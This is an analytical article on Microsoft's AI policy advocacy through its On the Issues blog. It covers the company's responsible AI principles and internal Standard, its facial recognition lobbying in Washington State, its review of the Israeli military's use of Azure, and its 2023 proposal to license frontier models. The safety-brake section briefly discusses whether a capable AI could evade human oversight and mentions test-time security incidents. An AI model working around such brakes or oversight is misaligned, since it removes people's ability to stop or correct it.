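# Microsoft's On the Issues blog and the company's positions on AI policy

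## What the blog is and how Microsoft uses it

Microsoft On the Issues is the corporate blog on which Microsoft sets out its positions on law and public policy and announces its social commitments. It began on 9 January 2009, well before legislators took up artificial intelligence (AI). In the opening post, *Welcome to Microsoft On The Issues*, Brad Smith, then the company's general counsel, presented the blog as a more direct way to state the company's views than its earlier channels (Smith, 2009). His list of debates in which Microsoft already took part included online privacy, competition law, trade and immigration, but not AI. Smith also asked lawmakers to devote a large part of the stimulus package then before the US Congress to job training.

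The technology trade association ACT welcomed the launch the same day in *Welcome to the party* (2009) and pointed out that Verizon, Cisco and Google already ran policy blogs. PRWeek, a public relations trade magazine, interviewed Smith about his plans, and its article survives in a blogger's copy, *Microsoft launches a policy blog* (2012). The company was aiming at people who follow public affairs in other technology firms, universities, think tanks, government and the press. Customers do not appear among the intended readers. Smith expected 30 to 50 employees to write for the blog eventually, mostly from the legal and government staff or the business leadership. The blog is advocacy aimed at people who make policy or write about it, so its posts are good evidence of what Microsoft wants from governments but weaker evidence of what the company does.

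Lawyers and policy staff were prominent among the blog's early writers. The bylines in Microsoft's archive of posts up to April 2014 include Smith and a deputy general counsel, as well as the head of technology policy and a full-time blog editor. The range of writers is now wider. Microsoft's list of posts on responsible AI, which runs to 27 October 2026, includes posts by Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, who writes about the company's internal rules, and Steven Masada, who manages the Digital Crimes Unit, Microsoft's team for pursuing cybercriminals. Other officers write about elections, child and consumer safety, and education.

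Smith is still the blog's chief voice on what governments should do. He was president and chief legal officer by 2018 and is now vice chair and president. The trade publication MeriTalk has credited him with about twenty years in the company's top legal and regulatory posts. He also leads Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Council with the chief technology officer, so he shares responsibility for the rules Microsoft applies to itself while also asking governments for rules.

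### How a position comes out

Major posts usually appear alongside other material. On 25 May 2023 Smith published "How Do We Best Govern AI?" on the blog, and the same text served as the foreword to Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI* (2023), released that day. The first part of the paper offered governments five proposals, and the second described how Microsoft governs AI inside the company.

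The white paper proposed licensing for the most capable foundation models, which people in the field call frontier models. A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Smith's example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Licensing here means that a company may not develop or release a product until a government body has approved the product or its maker.

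Smith presented the paper the same morning at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. His speech followed the five proposals but added material that was not in the foreword. He told the story of Elisha Otis, who cut the cable of his own elevator before a crowd to show that its brake would hold. He also demonstrated a forthcoming Microsoft product, an assistant that turned a memo on the CHIPS Act into a slide presentation in 29 seconds. Although the demonstration helped promote that product, Smith told the audience that he had not come, like the typical technology executive, to tell Washington to buy his products.

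Five days later, Smith released the recording as an episode of his podcast, under almost the same title as the paper (Smith, 2023, *Governing AI*). The episode notes link to the video, the full paper and the blog post, labeled there as the executive summary. A reader who found any one of these could find the others.

The Seattle technology site GeekWire covered the event the same day in *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, which listed the five points. The Asian Development Bank reprinted Smith's *How Do We Best Govern AI?* in full on one of its websites, Competition Policy International ran it for competition lawyers, and newspapers.org carried an excerpt. Such reprints reach new readers but add no scrutiny of the company's claims. The development bank's version carries a note that it appeared in collaboration with Microsoft, so it is not a sign of independent endorsement.

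Microsoft used the pattern again within weeks. Smith adapted the material for Brussels into a chapter of a report on AI in Europe, a keynote speech on 29 June and a blog post, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023). An Indian edition was closer to the American one. Smith's *India's AI Opportunity* opened with the same quotation, and the accompanying report added Indian case studies to the two original parts.

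Microsoft had used this method before the 2023 campaign. On 6 December 2018, Smith called for laws on facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of faces, in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (transcript in Brookings Institution, *Facial Recognition*, 2018). A blog post with the detailed recommendations accompanied the speech, as Microsoft noted eleven days later in *Six principles to guide Microsoft's facial recognition work* (2018).

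### The principles and the two books

Posts about AI often refer to rules that Microsoft wrote for itself, the oldest of which are six principles. Microsoft published them in January 2018 in *The Future Computed*, a book about AI and society. Smith and Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI and research group, wrote the foreword and announced the book in a post of the same title on a different company blog. The principles are fairness; reliability and safety; privacy and security; inclusiveness, which covers the needs of people with disabilities; transparency about how a system works; and the accountability of those who design and deploy it. The first four depend on transparency and accountability, because nobody can correct an unfair system without knowing how it works and who is responsible for it.

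The explanations are more concrete than the list. Under fairness, the book describes a system that puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 70 percent. Even if the figure is accurate, a loan officer who reads it as "bad credit risk" will turn away every such applicant, including the 30 percent who would have repaid. Under reliability, it describes a research system that learned from hospital data that asthma patients die less often of pneumonia than other people, which is true because doctors treat them faster and more thoroughly. A hospital that followed the system might have sent home the patients who most needed to be admitted. Both examples support the conclusion that people who know the field must stay involved in the decision.

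Smith and Shum also thought governments would be in a better position to legislate once the technology had matured, society had agreed on principles, and companies had worked out good practice. They expected this to take more than a couple of years but less than two decades. Their model was privacy law, which grew out of principles in a 1973 US government report and led to a comprehensive European directive only in 1995. They rejected the idea that ethics and good practice would be enough without law. Even so, Smith was calling for legislation on facial recognition before the year was out, so the timetable did not hold for every use of AI.

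Shum acknowledged that Microsoft's practice was still far from its principles. He told Axios that the company would ideally have tests for bias that every AI product had to pass before it shipped, but that "we're not there yet" (*Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, 2018).

The second book, *Tools and Weapons* (Smith and Browne, 2019), reached a general audience and discusses AI alongside privacy, cybercrime, social media and inequality. Carol Ann Browne was Microsoft's senior director of communications. According to the description from its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book argues that companies that create technology must accept more responsibility for the future and that governments must regulate faster. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Tools and Weapons* (2019) quotes the book's claim that technology companies "bear responsibility" for the world they helped to create. AI and Faith's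 reviewer found nothing startling in the opinions themselves but was surprised to hear them from a technology executive.

The book's main contributions to the blog were this call for speed and several phrases. Its chapter on AI and ethics is titled "Don't ask what computers can do, ask what they should do," a sharper version of a line in *The Future Computed*. Smith opened the May 2023 post with the chapter's title. That post also repeats the book's image of technology as both tool and weapon, and Smith's podcast takes its name from the book.

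### The Responsible AI Standard

In 2017 Microsoft set up a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts, which helped to draft the six principles. The company then created an Office of Responsible AI to coordinate the work, according to Microsoft's history of the programme. It turned the principles into binding instructions in the Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for building and releasing AI systems. The first version took effect inside the company in autumn 2019, and Microsoft made the second public on 21 June 2022.

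*Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2* (Microsoft, 2022) divides each principle into goals and each goal into requirements for the team that builds a product. It devotes eight pages to fairness but only one to privacy and security. The five accountability goals best show how the standard works. A team must write an impact assessment early, usually while defining the product, and get its reviewers' approval before development starts. It must revisit the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. If the system could do significant harm and meets the definition of a "sensitive use", the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI, which may impose further requirements.

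Version 2 also moved closer to the tests that Shum had wanted. Teams must set "Responsible Release Criteria" in advance and measure their product against them. For fairness, they must set any minimum level of performance for all demographic groups and the largest acceptable gap between groups. Missing a target does not automatically stop a release. A team that falls short on fairness must reconsider the design, document any factors that justify the remaining gap, and tell customers about it. A team that falls short on human oversight must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the problem until the team can fix it. The approval required before development is a firmer barrier, but Microsoft's own reviewers decide whether to grant it.

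The Standard led to product changes, by the company's account. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) announced that it was withdrawing features of its face-analysis service intended to infer a person's emotional state, gender or age. Experts had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is or how to infer one from a face. The same post discusses a March 2020 academic study, which showed that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft admitted that its own pre-release tests, which had missed the problem, had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. It then wrote the lesson into the new version of the Standard.

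By 2026 that version no longer fitted the products. Under it, teams were to assess one AI system and its intended uses, but newer products combine several models with tools, stored memory and outside data, and some act as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Crampton's post *Responsible AI in 2026*, published on 1 September 2026, announced a rewritten Standard that treats three layers separately: models at the base, platform services such as the tools developers use to build agents above them, and applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot on top. In 2023 Smith had urged legislators to adopt a similar division, with different legal duties for applications, models and the infrastructure beneath them.

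Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the latest in an annual series, describes core requirements that apply at every layer and scenario requirements that apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, or chatbots with which users may form emotional attachments. Microsoft can update the scenario requirements without rewriting the rest. A new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and deploys, whereas earlier versions covered only what it built. Microsoft counted roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses between 2019 and May 2023, and more than 450 in the year to June 2026.

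The purpose of the Standard has also shifted, in part, towards legal compliance. In 2022 Microsoft presented it as a way to fill the gap left by laws that had not caught up with AI. For the rewrite, its staff analysed more than 100 enacted or proposed laws, and one aim was to help product teams comply with them.

### Four kinds of post

The posts on AI fall roughly into four kinds, and each needs a different check. In some, Microsoft asks for legislation, as Smith did on 25 May 2023, and readers can check whether the company supports such laws when legislators write them. In others, Microsoft makes promises about its own conduct, such as the six principles for its facial recognition work that it published on 17 December 2018. Readers can compare those promises with what the company did afterwards.

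Reports on misuse come mostly from the Digital Crimes Unit. On 22 September 2026, Masada described the unit's action against EvilTokens, described in the post's title as "The AI Chatbot Built for Cybercrime." These reports draw on investigations that outsiders can rarely repeat. The remaining posts announce programmes and investments. Smith's post of 3 November 2025, for example, covers the company's $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates.

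Microsoft also describes smaller initiatives on the blog or in its account of its AI ethics. AI for Good applies Microsoft's technology to humanitarian, environmental and health problems. Skills programmes, now called Microsoft Elevate, work through schools and public libraries to teach people to use AI. In February 2020 the company signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed pledge whose principles largely overlap with Microsoft's own six.

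A single post can mix these kinds of post. In the May 2023 one, Microsoft called for licensing and promised an annual report on its AI practices. The balance between the kinds also changes over time. Microsoft lists twelve posts under Smith's name from September 2025 to July 2026. Six, all from 2025, announce investments, a datacentre or training schemes, and Smith does not call for a new AI law in any of the twelve titles.

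## Calls for law on facial recognition and government surveillance

Microsoft's campaign for a facial recognition law began with a dispute over one of its contracts. In January 2018 a company marketing blog about work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) included a sentence on how the agency might use facial recognition. In June, while the government was separating migrant children from their families at the southern border, a tweet about the blog spread quickly, and some people called on Microsoft to drop the contract. Smith replied in July with Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology*, in which he did not offer to cancel the contract. He wrote that it covered email, calendars, messaging and documents but not facial recognition, and that Microsoft had worked on no project connected with separating families.

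He argued instead that it was "more sensible to ask an elected government to regulate companies" than to have unelected companies regulate the government. He also made the practical argument that one company's refusal to sell would change little, because an agency could buy from another.

Smith therefore asked Congress to create a bipartisan expert commission, modeled on the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also listed questions for governments, such as whether shops should have to post notices and whether the law should set a minimum level of accuracy. One difficulty with the plan is that the government that would write the rules is also the customer whose conduct had caused the alarm. In response, Smith proposed that the commission also advise Congress on how to oversee the executive branch.

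### The December 2018 proposals

Five months later, in the post that accompanied his Brookings Institution speech, Smith no longer wanted to wait for a commission and asked governments to start passing laws in 2019. He argued mainly that competition puts pressure on every company to lower its standards, because a company that turns down a risky sale may lose it to a less careful rival. Smith called this a "commercial race to the bottom" and wanted the law to set a minimum standard that all companies had to meet. He accepted that a first law would leave questions open.

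His proposals addressed biased results, loss of privacy and mass surveillance by governments. To deal with bias, companies would have to let independent testers examine their services through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software submit images and receive results. Buyers could then choose the more accurate products. Trained people would also have to review results before any decision with serious consequences for a consumer.

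On privacy, a business that used facial recognition to identify customers would have to post a clear notice, and anyone who then walked in would count as having consented. Police could follow a particular person through public places only with a court order or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. Smith thought faces deserved the same protection as phones, and for the police rule he relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a June 2018 ruling in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone records that show where someone has been.

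The testing rule would probably have helped Microsoft against weaker competitors. In the same post, Smith reported that a US government evaluation of 127 algorithms had ranked Microsoft's among the most accurate. He had asked about a minimum accuracy standard in July, but he did not propose one. Under his plan, buyers could find out that a product was inaccurate, but its maker could keep selling it.

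Smith also announced six principles for Microsoft's own facial recognition work, separate from its six general principles for AI:

- **Fairness:** to strive for technology that treats all people fairly.
- **Transparency:** to document what the technology can and cannot do.
- **Accountability:** to encourage customers to keep people in control of consequential uses.
- **Non-discrimination:** to forbid unlawful discrimination in the terms of service.
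- **Notice and consent:** to encourage private customers to provide notice and obtain consent.
- **Lawful surveillance:** to argue for legal safeguards, and to refuse deployments that Microsoft believes would endanger democratic freedoms.

Most of these are promises to try or to encourage. The fourth forbids customers from doing something that is already illegal. Microsoft could lose business under the sixth, but it decides when the sixth applies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft adopts ethical principles aiming to bar misuse of face recognition technology* noted that Microsoft had not promised to stop selling to the police, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had asked.

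Reactions differed. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, found the company's solutions to two of the three dangers "surprisingly strong." The ACLU of Washington replied within a week with *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018), which argued that consent means nothing to someone whose only neighbourhood grocery store scans faces. It also objected that a rule about tracking named individuals would leave police free to scan everyone. More fundamentally, it objected that Smith took widespread use for granted when the public had yet to decide whether it wanted the technology at all. The ACLU of Washington asked Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to governments and to support a federal moratorium.

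### What Washington State enacted

Microsoft pursued its proposals in its home state of Washington, where it helped draft a 2019 bill that covered both government and business, according to Wired's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* (2020). The state Senate passed the bill, but the House added a requirement that companies certify, before deploying their technology, that it worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft opposed that version, and the bill died when the two chambers could not agree.

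Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate* reported that the company also lobbied against a rival bill drafted by the ACLU. That bill would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until several conditions were met, including a report from the state attorney general showing that the technology was equally accurate across skin colour, gender and age. Microsoft was thus willing to let outsiders test its product, but in both cases it opposed making equal accuracy a condition of use.

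In 2020 legislators split the work between two bills. Senate Bill 6280, whose main sponsor was Senator Joe Nguyen, covered government agencies, and Senate Bill 6281, the Washington Privacy Act, covered companies. Microsoft supported both, but only Senate Bill 6280 passed. The table compares Smith's December 2018 proposals with the text of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020).

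| Subject | Smith's proposal, December 2018 | SB 6280 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Companies open their services to independent testers through an API | Adopted for services that agencies deploy |
| Human review | Qualified people review results before consequential decisions about consumers | Adopted for agencies' decisions |
| Notice | Clear notice wherever a business identifies consumers | No rule for businesses; agencies must publish their plans |
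| Consent | Entering premises that display a notice counts as consent | Absent |
| Court orders | Order or emergency needed for ongoing surveillance of a specified person | Adopted and extended to other uses |

The law applies to state and local agencies. It affects vendors such as Microsoft only indirectly, by making agencies that deploy a service require the vendor to permit testing. If testers find material differences in performance between groups defined by, for example, race, skin tone, gender, age or disability, the vendor has ninety days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them. The law sets no minimum accuracy, but agencies must explain how they will deal with error rates above 1 percent.

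The act requires human review of decisions about matters such as housing, loans, jobs, health care and criminal justice. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to change the decision. Instead of a sign at the door, the act requires an agency to file a notice of intent, write an "accountability report" on the system, take public comments and hold at least three community meetings. The agency must publish the final report ninety days before using the system. It must also tell criminal defendants before trial if it has used facial recognition on them.

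The rule on surveillance goes further than Smith had asked. Except in an emergency, agencies need a warrant to follow a specified person over time, identify people in real time, or persistently track an unidentified person, for instance by keeping the person's facial template for more than 48 hours. A lesser court order is enough to find a missing person or identify a dead one. The act also forbids agencies from targeting people for their political or religious views, or for attending a lawful event.

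By 2020, Microsoft had abandoned the idea that people consent to facial recognition by entering a shop. In *The new Washington Privacy Act raises the bar for privacy* (2020), the company endorsed a rule that businesses must normally get people's permission before adding their faces to a database. The rule was part of the Washington Privacy Act, which did not pass. VentureBeat's *Washington Privacy Act fails in state legislature again* (2020) reported that the chambers could not agree on whether consumers, or only the attorney general, should be able to enforce the act. Microsoft had praised enforcement by the attorney general as strong in its post.

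According to Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the House amended Nguyen's bill to add testing, notice and consent rules for private companies. It also gave injured people a right to sue, with damages of at least $7,500 for each violation by a company. The Senate refused the changes. In *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020), the Association of Washington Cities urged cities to seek removal of the right to sue. The final compromise contained neither the rules for companies nor the right to sue.

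Smith had based his case on competition between companies, but the law set a minimum standard only for services used by government. It imposed no new duties on Washington's shops and employers or their vendors.

### The critics' case and Smith's reply

Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March 2020. He vetoed a task force on which advocacy groups for heavily surveilled communities would have held eight seats, because the budget had no money for it. In a statement that day, the ACLU of Washington (2020) repeated its call for a moratorium so that those communities could decide whether agencies should use the technology at all.

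In its fuller critique, ACLU of Washington argued that no regulator has to approve an agency's accountability report and that nothing happens to an agency that ignores the law. The House version would have required approval by a legislative body and allowed lawsuits, but the enacted version contains neither provision and no penalty.

The complaint about human review is sound but somewhat overstated. The branch called the requirement "loosely defined", but it left out the words that require training when it quoted the definition. Even with those words, the act does not specify what a reviewer must examine or how much evidence is enough, so a trained official could approve every match and still comply. The branch also warned that people tend to defer to a computer's output, and training in the system's limits may not prevent this.

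The branch also claimed that agencies could scan whole crowds "without any restrictions." The claim is overstated, since live identification requires a warrant or an emergency. But an officer may run a face from recorded footage through a database without a warrant if the officer does not then track the person's movements.

Suspicion also grew because Nguyen worked as a program manager at Microsoft while serving in the part-time legislature. He told Wired that he was acting out of concern about misuse and that he needed the job because he had three children and a mortgage. He also said that his bill would increase regulation of technology companies and could not pass on his vote alone. When a House committee heard the bill, the only two witnesses in favour were Nguyen and a Microsoft representative. Seven people testified against it, including defence lawyers and representatives of the ACLU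 and of an association of sheriffs and police chiefs. Opponents said that the industry was promoting weak rules to avoid a debate about whether to allow the technology at all, a form of what critics of business call regulatory capture. The police objection complicates that charge, because the bill did restrict police, a powerful group of users.

In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, published on the day of the signing, Smith disclosed that Nguyen, the law's main sponsor, worked for the company. The disclosure comes in the second-to-last paragraph, after the whole case for the law, in a sentence thanking legislators.

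In the same post, Smith responded to supporters of a moratorium by arguing that many debates, including Washington's in 2019, had ended in deadlock over whether to ban facial recognition, and that legislators had made progress once they asked how agencies should use it. He described the law as a beginning that the public could improve. Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a three-year moratorium, called the result "a sensible compromise" in Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. Smith's account of the deadlock was incomplete. Legislators did fail to pass a moratorium in 2019, but Microsoft's opposition to the House's accuracy requirement also helped defeat that year's bill.

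The law remains in force in 2026. WaTech's *Facial Recognition* explains how agencies other than WaTech, the state's technology agency, file their notices and reports. Counsel Stack's *Meaningful human review*, a copy of the 2026 code, states the review requirement in the same words as the 2020 act. Smith had argued for accepting a modest first step because legislators could improve it later, but they have not improved the human review requirement.

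### Sales to the military and the police

Smith's view that elected governments should set the limits also shaped what Microsoft sold. In October 2018, between his two posts on facial recognition, he used Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) to address employees who objected to military work. He wrote that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that Microsoft would raise the ethical questions about AI in war. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) quoted his main argument, that leaving the market would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate."

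Organizations such as the ACLU take part in public debate without being suppliers, which weakens that argument, although a supplier may know more about the products and have better access to officials. Smith later put the commitment more bluntly at a defence forum where, according to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military*, he promised the armed forces "all the technology we create. Full stop." Unlike the facial recognition principles, which allowed Microsoft to refuse a police deployment, this promise left it no room to refuse the military.

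Microsoft took a stricter position on police use in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Smith said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before. Smith added that Microsoft was not supplying the software to any US police department at the time, so the pledge could affect only future sales.

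The pledge went beyond the Washington state law that Smith had praised ten weeks earlier. That law, due to take effect in July 2021, would allow the state's police to use facial recognition, but under the pledge they could not buy it from Microsoft. On this point, the company had moved close to what the ACLU asked of it in 2018. Smith set no end date for the pledge, which was to last until there was a national law. Because it was company policy, Microsoft could change it without a vote or a hearing, and whether the company still applies it in 2026 is unconfirmed.

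### The Israeli military's use of Azure

The hardest test of Microsoft's position on surveillance involved not its facial recognition product but Azure, the cloud platform on which customers rent storage, computing power and AI services. Smith had foreseen the problem in July 2018, when he wrote that a company can control a complete service more easily than what others build on its general infrastructure.

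In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI technologies to target or harm people there. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other providers' clouds.

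On 6 August The Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Amnesty International's summary, Unit 8200, an elite military intelligence unit, had used Azure to store, replay and analyse millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company opened a new review under the law firm Covington & Burling.

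Smith reported the first results to employees on 25 September. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry. SC Media went further than Smith, writing that the review had confirmed the use of Microsoft's tools for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for military purposes.

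The episode revealed a conflict between Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance and its promise not to read customers' content. Because of that promise, its investigators worked from financial records, internal documents and messages, and Smith thanked The Guardian for information from sources the company could not reach. This suggests that Microsoft can act against a customer once someone else exposes misuse, but might not discover the misuse itself.

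The decision also fits poorly with the July 2018 principle, because an unelected company restricted what an elected government could do with its technology. Smith defended the September 2025 restriction by saying that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers, and he didn't call for legislation in his message. He had also written in 2018, though, that companies still had ethical duties of their own. No law of the kind he wanted covered this case, and Microsoft relied on its terms of service instead.

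The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the cut-off a positive step. By May 2026 EFF had joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in a letter asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. Microsoft closed the inquiry the following month with a public account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in which the company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* also listed periodic reviews of whether customers comply with Microsoft's rules, especially in conflict zones, and new channels for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

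Periodic reviews could address the weakness that The Guardian exposed if Microsoft can detect misuse without opening customers' files. The people who set up a protest camp at its headquarters in August 2025 wanted more than better checks, and a year later they were still calling on the company to end its work for the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

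## The proposal to license powerful AI models and its critics

Microsoft moved from general support for AI regulation to a licensing plan in less than four months. In Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment*, published on 2 February 2023, Smith wrote that progress the company had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023. He wanted new laws because some organizations would not adopt responsible practices voluntarily, but he thought the laws should "center on the highest risk applications." That meant regulating uses of AI rather than the models behind them, and he did not mention licences.

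By 25 May, when *Governing AI* came out, Microsoft wanted governments to regulate the most powerful models too. It argued that developers cannot fully predict what these models will do. Even after rigorous testing, the company had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to a controlled group of users. Rules about particular uses will miss the uses that nobody foresaw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing regime the week before. Microsoft endorsed his request and called for a new regulator to run the regime.

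The white paper contained five proposals:

1. Build on existing government frameworks, especially the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
2. Require safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Give different legal duties to the companies that provide applications, models and infrastructure.
4. Make AI more transparent and give academic and nonprofit researchers access to it.
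5. Form partnerships between governments and companies to use AI on social problems.

### Safety brakes

A safety brake lets people slow or stop an AI system. Microsoft suggested that an infrastructure system needs one if it acts on a large network, handles physical inputs and outputs, works with at least some autonomy, and could cause harm on a large scale. A chatbot that answers a utility's customers would not need one.

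Designated systems would have to detect unintended behaviour and be able to shut down. Their operators would test them regularly and show that people could still control them. The systems could run only in licensed datacentres, so that people could intervene there if the brake in the application failed.

Microsoft anticipated the objection that a sufficiently capable AI system might work around the brake. It replied that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight. The finding applied only to the models of early 2023, and Microsoft agreed that testing had to continue. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that by October 2026, security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests had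 caused concern. The 2023 results are no longer enough to determine whether a brake would work, though the incidents do not prove that it would fail.

### Duties at three layers

Applications are the products people use, such as ChatGPT. For these, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing law. Laws against discrimination in mortgage lending, for example, still apply when a bank uses AI. Regulators would need more staff who understand the technology, but in many areas they would not need new laws.

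Microsoft wanted the new agency to license a small group of models that it called "highly capable." It suggested that the agency first identify these models by the computing power used to train them, then move quickly to testing what they can do. Microsoft admitted that the first measure would become outdated, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation.

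To obtain a licence, a developer would give notice of large training runs and look for dangerous abilities. Its own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

Datacentres that develop or run these models would need a separate licence. Their operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls, which limit the sale of AI chips and models abroad. Microsoft thought datacentres were a good place to enforce the rules because highly capable models depend on specialised chips and huge amounts of computing power. As an example, it cited the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI in Iowa, which had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors.

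Microsoft connected these duties in a scheme it called KY3C, a name that extends "know your customer," the rule that makes banks verify who their clients are. Under KY3C, a developer must know its cloud, which means using a licensed datacentre. The company that deals directly with a customer must know who that customer is, at least for sensitive uses. The third duty is to label or otherwise mark content, such as a video, so that people can tell when AI has produced or altered it.

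### A power grid under the scheme

Suppose a developer trains a highly capable model, hosts it on another company's cloud and sells a power grid operator access to it. The operator uses the model to balance supply and demand.

Before training starts, the developer notifies the agency and checks that the cloud company's datacentre has a licence. The cloud company may also have to report the work, because Microsoft suggested that datacentre operators tell the agency about any use of computing power that looks like a large training run. The agency could then catch a developer that had failed to give notice. Before selling access to the model, the developer tests it and obtains a licence to deploy it.

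When the grid operator applies for access, the developer must verify the operator's identity. The cloud company might have to as well, since running a grid is a sensitive use. Microsoft left open which company would collect and keep the customer's data. The operator does not need a licence for the model, but it must test its control system and show that its staff can stop the system. To run the system in its own datacentre, it needs a licence for that datacentre.

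The first brake is in the control system, where the grid's staff can use it. The second is in the datacentre, where the cloud company can intervene if the first fails. The white paper is inconsistent about who must build the first brake. In his foreword, Smith assigns this to the system's operators, but the detailed pages assign it to the developers. "Developer" is also ambiguous in this case, because it could mean the company that made the model or the one that wrote the control software around it.

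The comparison with Elisha Otis's elevator is also limited because a stopped elevator is safe, but a power grid that loses its controller still needs someone to match supply with demand. A brake would help the grid only if staff or a simpler backup system could take over immediately, which Microsoft did not explicitly require in its four steps.

### The plan abroad and in the Senate

For foreign audiences, Microsoft mainly changed the starting point of its proposals. The American edition began with NIST's voluntary framework. In June, Smith told Europeans that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would be "an important benchmark," and he mentioned NIST's work as a parallel effort elsewhere. Microsoft also lists a 5 October post on AI governance in Japan. The EU's final AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents,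 but it does not require a license or other approval before release.

Smith presented the plan to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, had just published a framework for legislation. They wanted to license companies developing high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body, make companies liable for harm, and let injured people sue.

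In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" and supported its licensing regime. He repeated the proposals for brakes and KY3C, and stated more clearly than the white paper that developers should build the brakes and that whoever deploys a system should test it. The senators put more weight on lawsuits than Microsoft's licensing plan had, but Smith agreed that Congress should replace Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI.

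Senator Jon Ossoff asked Smith what a licence would cover. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy a model, although developers might have to tell an authority when training began and ended. He compared a future "GPT-12" to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before an airline can fly it. His answer narrowed the plan in Microsoft's white paper, which had referred to a licence "to develop or deploy."

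Smith also described a case that his plan might miss, in which an academic builds an open model that does only four things well but could help someone create the next pandemic virus. Such a model would need fewer chips and less data than GPT-4, so a threshold based on computing power might not cover it. Smith called this "the conundrum" and did not claim to have solved it.

The other two witnesses had different doubts. William Dally, the chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed out that most trained models fit on a large USB drive and that developers can train them in any country. He therefore thought governments could regulate the use of models more effectively than their creation. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that lawmakers who begin with guardrails never ask whether a system should exist. He wanted to ban some uses, including emotion recognition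 and biometric surveillance in public.

Hawley asked Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot from 13 and verify users' ages, steps the company could take without a law. Smith declined to commit to a higher age, arguing that children could use such tools to learn algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith replied, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

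### The regulatory capture objection

Critics of licensing feared regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Applied to Microsoft's plan, the argument is that large companies can pay for licences, and Microsoft also sells the infrastructure that would need one. On this reasoning, licensing would hurt smaller rivals and open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

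The first two steps are hard to dispute, because outside testing and continuous monitoring require specialists, and Microsoft already had almost 350 people working on responsible AI. Smith told Ossoff that a licence should be within reach of more than a few large companies, but he gave no detailed plan for achieving this.

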